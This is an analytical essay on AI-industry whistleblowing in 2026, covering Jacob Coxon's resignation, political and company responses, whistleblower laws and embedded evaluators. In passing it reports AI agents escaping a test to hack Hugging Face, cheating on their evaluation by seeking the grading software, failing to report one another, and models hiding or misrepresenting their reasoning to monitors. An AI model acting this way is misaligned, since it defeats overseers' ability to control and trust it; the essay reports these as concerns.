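When Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, he published a warning that reached about six million people. Jacob Coxon gave a similar warning in seven posts on 8 September 2026, which reached far more. The first had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo.

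Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, after a longer period at OpenAI, and his research was on training models, not safety. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his first shares. Leaving before then suggests he was sincere, but it doesn't make him an authority on how Anthropic makes decisions.

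He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. The first claim was not new. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

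His claim about what executives say in private was more of a disclosure, and his former colleagues could confirm it. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company was not clearly on track to find a way to control superhuman systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". paddo thinks this support from inside the company explains why the posts spread.

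It must have helped, but there are other explanations. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had prepared the publicity. He also had better timing than Leike, because an incident that July had made warnings about losing control of AI easier to believe. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that about 700 agents followed one that led the attack.

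### What Congress and the companies did after Coxon's posts

Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Some who seldom debated AI joined in. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. They were plainly responding to Coxon and the colleagues who backed him, so he influenced what politicians talked about that week.

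Coxon had much less visible influence on legislation. According to paddo, Senator Bernie Sanders had already been drafting the bill to pause AI that he promised after Coxon's posts. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the posts with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. But one of the three, Senate majority leader John Thune, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while".

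Leaders of the House of Representatives showed no sign of hurrying. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker planned to use them for a narrower bill on data centres. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

The Speaker of New York's City Council asked former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of major AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The invitation gave him access to decision-makers within a month of leaving the industry, although the council was already considering several AI safety bills.

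On 12 September, four days after the posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Coxon may have forced them to respond, but the timing alone does not establish this.

Amodei (2026) gives two other reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had started to speed up AI development that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could cause a catastrophe. His employees had been asking for ways to slow down since July, and he had signed their letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said he favoured slowing down two days before Coxon posted.

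Amodei's essay contains a three-step plan, including a promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He would have had trouble preparing this in four days. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay or how strongly he worded it, since Anthropic was about to go public and had reason to answer a famous critic. Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, and Amodei wrote that his plan "does not mean halting model training".

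In November Amodei made part of the plan more precise by saying that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on improving later ones. He called this a small first step and an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the wait hopelessly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI might reach a critical level after six more generations of Anthropic's models, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Even if Coxon helped to bring about the September announcement, the most concrete limit that followed was a delay of two weeks per model.

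### Checking a collection of success stories

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has tried to record what insiders achieve. Its *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* presents six named cases and 16 anonymous ones. Four of the named cases are Haugen, Gebru, Jones, and Kokotajlo with the other "Right to Warn" signatories. The other two are from elsewhere in the technology industry: Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google in 2018 over a censored search engine it was planning for China, and Lukasz Krupski, a Tesla technician in Norway who leaked company documents.

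AIWI found that the company changed something in all six cases. But AIWI picked its 22 cases from more than 70, and it may have been less likely to include cases in which nothing changed. It relied on public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but did not contact the companies. It also exists to help insiders speak up, so it has a reason to show that this works.

Some of AIWI's claims do not fit the dates. It says that Haugen significantly influenced the introduction of two laws on online platforms, the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The European Commission proposed the first in December 2020, and the British government published a draft of the second in May 2021, months before her disclosures, so she could only have affected later versions. There is a good case that she did so in Britain, because she testified to the parliamentary committee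 that examined the draft and its report cited her evidence.

AIWI also says that Krupski's reports to regulators contributed to Tesla's recall of two million vehicles in December 2023. That may be right, but the American road safety agency had opened the investigation behind the recall in August 2021, after a series of crashes and nearly two years before newspapers first reported on Krupski's documents. Krupski suffered greatly for his part. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he was still out of work when AIWI published its review.

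Google ended the Chinese search project, as Poulson had wanted, but he was one of many people who put pressure on the company over it. An anonymous insider had revealed the project before Poulson resigned, about 1,400 employees had signed a letter of protest, and the American vice-president publicly told Google to stop.

In Jones's case, AIWI lists a public acknowledgement from OpenAI, which made the image model Microsoft used. OpenAI did respond publicly, but it said the method Jones had reported did not bypass its safety systems.

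AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* points out that the anonymous cases from a single year outnumber the named cases from nearly a decade, but AIWI selected both groups, so the comparison depends on its choices. Some of the 16 cases also have little to do with wrongdoing or safety, such as one about slow progress on a data-centre project OpenAI had announced.

Another of the 16 is among the strongest examples of influence at any AI company. In August 2025 a journalist obtained an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after the journalist asked about them. A senator cited the journalist's article when he opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies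 soon afterwards. Without the leak, Meta would have had little reason to withdraw rules it had formally approved. The source has never been publicly named and had this influence without a famous resignation or a large audience.

Good information from insiders does not always change what a company does. In April 2025 insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. Marta, the imaginary test engineer, knew something similar about her own employer. OpenAI is not known to have lengthened the tests in response. Longer tests can delay a product, which costs a company more than disowning a rule about children.

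### Where they went next

The people who spoke up have taken very different jobs since.

| Person | Position when speaking up | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Leaving Google | Founded DAIR, a research institute, with more than $3.7 million |
| Shane Jones | Employee of Microsoft | Stayed at Microsoft |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dismissed by OpenAI | Founded an investment firm that focuses on AI |
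| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former OpenAI employee | Runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation |
| Jacob Hilton | Former OpenAI employee | Runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation |
| William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler | Former OpenAI employees | Joined Anthropic |
| Neel Nanda | Employee of Google DeepMind | Stayed and leads a research team |
| Jacob Coxon | Leaving Anthropic | Said he was leaving the AI industry |

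By joining Anthropic, Saunders and Ziegler regained current knowledge of how a leading developer works, and they can now compare two companies from the inside. Ziegler's job is to test Anthropic's safety methods for weaknesses, so he may be able to get problems fixed without publicity.

On the other hand, any criticism they make of OpenAI now helps Anthropic, its main competitor, as Todor Markov's accusation against Altman did. Their silence about Anthropic is also hard to interpret, because they may have nothing to complain about or may prefer to complain to managers.

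Anthropic leaves its staff relatively free to report dangers. A January 2026 index of AI companies' safety practices gave it full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety, according to AIWI. OpenAI and Google scored seven out of ten, while Meta and xAI scored zero. However, a written assurance does not show what would happen to an employee who relied on it.

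Kokotajlo has the most freedom to speak, because no AI company pays him and he never signed OpenAI's exit agreement. He has also had access to powerful people. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published the month before. But his inside knowledge is more than two years old.

When NPR asked Kokotajlo about the attack on Hugging Face, he commented on an investigation by other people, much as the engineers who left General Electric had done after nuclear accidents. He said he had expected some of the agents to report the others, but none had. Admitting this mistake probably made him more believable. His weakness as a witness is that his organisation is built around forecasts of dramatic change and would find it awkward to conclude that none is coming.

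Nanda can see more than Kokotajlo of what happens inside a developer, but he is probably less free to describe it. DeepMind does not seem to have held the letter against him, but he had asked the whole industry to change its rules without accusing his employer of anything in particular. Jones took a bigger risk by publicly accusing Microsoft over one of its products, and he kept his job. Of these cases, his is the best evidence that an insider can do both.

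Aschenbrenner can speak freely about technology, but his firm's profits may depend on what people believe about AI. Coxon avoided this kind of conflict by leaving the industry, but he also gave up the chance to learn anything new from the inside.

Nobody has systematically compared these paths, and the people who took them differed from the start. A safety movement or an industry is probably better informed when some former insiders take each path than when they all take the same one.

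### Employees who speak together

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the American government for help in controlling the speed of AI development, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Their number had passed 1,300 by early September.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

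This is a request for the means to slow AI development, and someone could sign it without believing that development should slow yet. Some news reports made it sound stronger. ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. An employee risks little by signing a letter that the boss has signed too, so a signature is weak evidence of how strongly any one employee feels. The leaders' signatures also make it harder to tell insiders pressing a company from a company presenting its own policy. When Amodei used the letter's title for his plan in September, he was citing a letter he had signed. But the letter gave ordinary staff a safe way to say publicly that they were worried, and the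 heads of rival companies could see from it that many of each other's employees would support a joint slowdown, which could make an agreement between them easier to reach.

In November, employees anonymously made much more alarming claims. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. They also said that models had become harder to contain in tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

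OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training one recent model to improve security. Neither company denied that the debates were taking place. Both replies describe steps the companies had already taken, so they do not show that the article changed anything. The article is too recent for its later effects to be clear.

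The letter and the article show that insiders who act as a group must choose whether to give their names. More than a thousand people signed a cautious request to a government, while the people who made serious claims about their own employers' models stayed anonymous. Readers cannot tell how many of the anonymous insiders worked on those models or how many of their colleagues would disagree.

### Warnings that lack facts

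Many of these warnings contain few facts that an outsider could check. The journalist Casey Newton made this complaint about the "Right to Warn" letter in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. He sympathized with people who warn of problems that have not happened yet. But he thought the signatories had failed to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions, and had said surprisingly little about what safe development would look like.

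He found only one specific allegation in the news coverage. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later that month it confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed it. The allegation was minor but specific enough for someone to establish that it was largely true.

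The signatories replied that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. This answer is fair, though limited. They had asked for the right to reveal confidential information about risks because they did not have it.

Confidentiality does not excuse every vague warning. Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. He made this serious, specific claim without publishing anything that would help a thief. Sharma could probably have described the kind of decision that troubled him without revealing a trade secret. An insider can also tell a regulator which questions to ask, even if she cannot answer them.

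Another defence is that the most important warnings are about the future, so there may be no incident or document to reveal. A researcher who thinks nobody will be able to control the next generation of AI cannot prove it with a document. She can still say what result would change her mind, or what her company has promised to do if a test goes badly. Outsiders could then check whether the company keeps that promise.

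By the time Coxon resigned, the public had a detailed example of AI escaping human control. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack and then invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that the agents had already worked out how to cheat on the test they were taking, and that most of those involved in the attack were trying to access the software that would grade them. NPR reports that independent researchers also found other incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and did not disclose. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and he learned about it from a company's disclosure and an outside investigation, not from a whistleblower.

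## What the law protects when a danger is not illegal

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government before it happened. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a rule, but running a risky test may not break any.

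Suppose Marta, the test engineer, finds signs that her company's new model could attack hospital computers across a region without anyone directing it. Her managers think the one-week test was good enough and plan to release the model on Friday. No law sets a minimum length for the test or forbids the release. She wants to show her test results to someone who could delay the release. Whether the company may fire her for that depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells.

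The main laws are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, two older state laws, and the European Union's rules. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which has not passed.

| Law | Does it cover a lawful danger? | Who may receive the report | Former employees and contractors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | No | Government agencies, managers | Contractors not covered | In force |
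| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes, if substantial and specific | Public bodies, supervisors | Both covered | In force |
| SB 53 | Only if it could be catastrophic | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Neither mentioned | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Often | Company channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Both covered | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
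| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Both covered | Not passed |

### Older laws

The United States has no general whistleblower law covering employees of private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for subjects such as nuclear safety and shareholder fraud. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only when federal employees make them.

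California's older law protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, according to LawAI, but Marta has no violation to report. Most states protect only reports of broken laws, and Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception. On this point she would be better off in a New York office than in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

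Since the late 1990s, British law has protected workers who reveal that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. This matters for staff at Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

### SB 53

SB 53 was written for cases like Marta's, but it protects few people. It defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Marta probably qualifies because she tests models for dangerous behaviour. The engineers who train the model may know more about what it can do, but they probably don't qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects.

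The danger must also be very large. Marta needs reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
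- the model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Marta's fear about hospitals fits the second kind if enough patients could be hurt. But if she feared that human hackers would direct the attack themselves, with the model's help, her fear would probably not fit, however many patients were at risk. A chatbot that slowly harmed thousands of teenagers would not fit either, because there would be no single incident.

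An employee does not have to meet the catastrophe threshold if the company has broken its own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Marta's company had promised a four-week test in its framework, cutting the test to one week would be a violation, and she could report it without showing that anyone might die. Even the engineers who train the model could report it, under California's older law. But because broken promises can be reported, companies have a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

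The law protects Marta if she takes her results to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or another covered employee with the power to look into the problem. It does not protect her if she gives them to a newspaper or an outside safety group. The law does not mention former employees, so if she resigns before going to the attorney general, a court may have to decide whether it still protects her.

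An employee who sees a danger that is not illegal could first report it inside the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell staff their rights.

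If the company fires her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order it to keep her on while the case continues, and must consider whether her dismissal would scare other employees out of speaking up.

This makes a lawsuit much easier to win, but only for people whose reports the law covers. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her objections would probably not meet SB 53's catastrophe threshold, so the favourable rules on proof might not help her even if she is right about why OpenAI fired her.

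From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summaries should provide the first official evidence of how often insiders use the law.

### The European Union

European law addresses this problem by making more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many EU laws, including, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm.

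If Marta worked in Paris, she could report that a one-week test was too short to assess the danger to hospitals. No rule sets the length of the test, but the company may have broken its general duty to assess and reduce such risks. She needs reasonable grounds for her belief, but she does not have to be right. The directive's definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

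The directive covers many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, volunteers, suppliers' workers, job applicants and former workers. A confidentiality agreement cannot make people liable for a report if they had reasonable grounds to think they needed to reveal the information to expose the breach.

The law also protects people who go public in some cases, including when the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or when the person reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. Marta might meet the second condition because the release is due on Friday, but a court could later decide that she should have gone to the authorities first.

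The EU's protection is weakest for the people who know most, because American developers do much of their research in California, where a French court cannot easily get someone her job back. Since November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has run an online channel for anonymous tips, but an American employee who used it would have to rely mainly on anonymity for protection. The act may also not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own use and never offers in Europe.

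### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give Marta much better protection than SB 53. It would cover any employee or contractor, current or former, and would not require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager.

The bill would also protect people who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, like those William Saunders described at OpenAI when he spoke to the Senate in 2024. It would forbid companies from blacklisting people after they leave. But it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so it probably would not help Marta if a company she had never worked for refused to hire her.

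When a danger is lawful, the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to it, if it is substantial and specific, but not reports of the danger itself. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress delete the phrase about the company's response. It argues that whistleblowers would have to establish both the danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

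This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill also protects people who reasonably believe there was such a failure, even if they are wrong. The phrase causes a bigger problem for the first person to notice a danger. If Marta tells her manager about a danger nobody else has noticed, the company has not yet had a chance to respond badly. A court might well protect her anyway, but she cannot be sure it will when she decides whether to speak.

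The federal bill is weaker than SB 53 in one respect. It would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it would not punish the company for making people sign agreements that appear to forbid such reports. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to copy the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers, because many employees don't know that such a clause is unenforceable.

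The bill would give a successful whistleblower her job back and twice her lost pay, but it also does not say whether lost pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures suggesting that Anthropic's engineers receive about half their pay in shares. If Marta's $400,000 a year were half salary and half shares, and a court counted only her salary, double pay for a year out of work would be $400,000, the same amount she would have earned by staying silent.

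Gitau and colleagues also want to protect employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Without this protection, a company could put great pressure on a foreign researcher through the ordinary step of ending her visa sponsorship.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, but it was still with its first committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In early December Congress was still working on the defence bill, and the protections were not law.

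If the amendment fails, both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and supporters will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Three of the six original Senate sponsors were Democrats, so the change in control is unlikely to hurt the bill. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so the bill would still need Republican support.

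### What the companies promise

A company can protect reports that the law does not. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and promises to protect employees' right to make protected disclosures. But that promise may add little in Marta's case, because the law determines which disclosures are protected.

In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic said staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it. Reports about that executive could go to the board. This process can cover lawful conduct, since a company can break its own policy without breaking the law, but it does not help an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak.

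Anthropic also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. That promise and OpenAI's decision to drop such clauses both leave confidentiality agreements in force, so Marta still could not publish her test results after leaving.

Both companies investigate reports about themselves. That may work well for a fault nobody had noticed, because managers have the knowledge and authority to fix it quickly. It is less likely to work when the chief executive has already seen the evidence and decided to go ahead.

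### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker propose a government office that would receive and investigate reports about the whole industry. They make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the rules.
3. Forbid retaliation, and preferably look for it before anyone complains.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
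5. Accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or a website.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong computer security.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to examine its tips.
8. Publicise it through press releases and compulsory training.
9. Build trust in it, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Advise people who are unsure whether they have good reason to report.

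The office would mainly look for breaches of AI regulations, including limits on exporting AI chips. It could also help enforce an international agreement, since a country that secretly violated the agreement would have to worry that its own researchers might report the violation.

Beri and Baker suggest rewards above the SEC's 10% to 30%, because whistleblowers at AI companies may give up very well-paid careers. But the reward must be smaller than the penalty. If a company had to pay $10 million and the whistleblower received $12 million, the two could break the law together and share a $2 million profit.

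Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed. If honest companies often had to pay penalties because of false reports, they would have less reason to obey the rules. The office therefore needs enough staff to reject bad tips, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. Sorting tips could be harder in AI. An investigator can compare an invoice with a bank statement, but checking whether a model is dangerous may take weeks of tests by specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

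Another worry is that money might displace moral motives. Someone who would have reported a danger out of duty might hesitate if colleagues would assume she did it for the reward. Beri and Baker acknowledge that experiments on this question have produced conflicting results, but they judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the risk. Evidence from fraud cases partly supports them, since lawsuits increased when rewards rose.

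Leaks of sensitive technology are a more serious problem in AI than in most industries. A report about a model's ability to design a weapon might contain part of the design. An office that collected such reports from every leading developer would also be an attractive target for foreign spies. Beri and Baker's recommendation on computer security is meant to protect whistleblowers' names, but the office would have to protect the contents of their reports at least as well.

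Lawmakers can reduce this danger by limiting who receives reports. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and directs officials to strongly consider trade secrets and national security before passing them on. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the federal bill would protect more people and more kinds of report while safeguarding companies' legitimate interests. That seems achievable, because Marta can give her test results to an official without publishing them. But the public learns nothing if the official ignores her. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, unless they disclose classified information.

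Beri and Baker's reward cannot help in Marta's original case, because it is 30% of the penalty, and there is no penalty if no one has broken a rule. One answer is to turn more dangers into violations, as SB 53 does by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. But California offers no reward for reporting a violation. Even if it offered 30%, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so Marta would receive at most $300,000 for reporting one, or nine months' pay.

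The office could instead pay a fixed sum when a report led officials to do something useful, such as delaying a release. Officials would then have to decide whether the danger had been real, perhaps without finding out what would have happened otherwise. The payment would also reward alarming forecasts, which are hard to disprove. For dangers that break no rule, protection and good advice are probably a better place to start, and eight of the ten recommendations do not depend on a penalty.

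The AI Whistleblower Initiative already offers some of that advice through Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Before deciding whether to risk her job, Marta could ask whether one week is long enough to detect a certain kind of behaviour.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also give outsiders access, so that safety information does not depend on an employee taking a risk. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, which tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

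OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Unlike most whistleblowers, these evaluators can see current work, have the skills to judge it, and can describe problems without losing a salary from the company. They could also notice a danger that no employee had thought to report. If Marta's company had such evaluators, they might read her test results before Friday without her having to leak anything.

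However, evaluators have access only because the company grants it. An AI company that dislikes its evaluators could decline to renew their agreement, whereas a bank cannot remove an examiner for writing an unwelcome report. Evaluators who expect to need access next year therefore have a reason to choose their words carefully, as employees do. The agreed scope may also leave out the project that matters most. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result, so they have to rely on the evaluators to object if a company abuses its power to redact.

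The law gives evaluators little protection if they object. SB 53 covers only a developer's own employees. The federal bill would cover people the developer pays, which could exclude the staff of an organisation that tests a model without charge. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access under a written agreement. They point out that narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers before. According to two senators who wrote the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company.

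An employee also can't assume she may tell an embedded evaluator everything. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects reports to evaluators. If Marta gives an evaluator a document outside the agreed scope, the company might treat it as a leak. Only weeks before announcing its own agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside organisation. The companies could solve much of this problem by stating in writing what employees may share with the evaluators.

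Some politicians want to stop relying on the companies' consent. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors at every AI company. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used or released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI, and notes that none of the three would override stronger state laws. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. In the meantime, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

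## Whether findings from other industries apply to AI developers

Banks and nuclear plants have had outside inspectors for decades, whereas AI developers began giving evaluators similar access only in 2026. The industries may differ in other ways that affect what an insider can achieve. The case for applying the older research to AI has five premises:

1. Insiders know important things that outsiders do not.
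2. There is a standard against which outsiders can judge a company's conduct.
3. Some body can act on a report.
4. Speaking up makes it hard to work in the field again.
5. Expertise stays useful after someone leaves.

If all five hold for AI, the older findings should apply to it too. If one fails, only the findings that depend on it are in doubt. For example, rewards could still persuade AI employees to report fraud even if their technical knowledge went out of date within a year.

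### How much more insiders know

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, has tried to estimate the insiders' advantage. In *How useful is the information you get*, Shlegeris (2026) imagines a crystal ball that would tell him everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He compares this with taking a job at a frontier developer and seeing what its employees see. He guessed that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were 2.5. The company staff he had asked gave a similar median answer, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

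The estimate is low partly because Shlegeris already knows a lot. He often talks to researchers at the companies, and some of them tell him things that seem to be leaks. A legislator's assistant who relies on newspapers would learn far more from a job at OpenAI, so an insider can probably tell most officials more than the estimate implies. Shlegeris has also chosen to work outside the companies, which might make him more likely to think that outsiders miss little.

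He considers three kinds of information and thinks the most important is how companies make their models safe and how their managers respond to problems. For instance, he says the public knows very little about how developers carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. One reader replied that the companies had already published a fair amount about it.

The next most important is what new models can do. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten. Shlegeris ranks algorithms and model designs last, because few of them have mattered for safety and most become public. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published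 them.

Some of these secrets lasted much longer than 2.5 months. But the estimate covers everything an employee learns, much of which well-connected outsiders already know or soon hear.

People disagree about how much more AI developers' employees know than outsiders. A reader replying to Shlegeris wrote that people inside a company can work on an idea for years before the company knows it will succeed, and that developers seem to have kept many trade secrets. But the reader could not reconcile this with how closely freely downloadable models follow the best private ones. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that ordinary employees may not learn the most important information because companies will reserve it for senior researchers, especially as the stakes rise. Shlegeris is more optimistic and thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the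 knowledge gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive.

### What the companies held back in 2026

Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, because competition was pushing companies to release models quickly. He thought it could then grow much larger if one company used AI to speed up its research and got so far ahead that it no longer needed to release its best models.

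By November, Mills had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and outsiders learned what the model could do when the company chose to show them.

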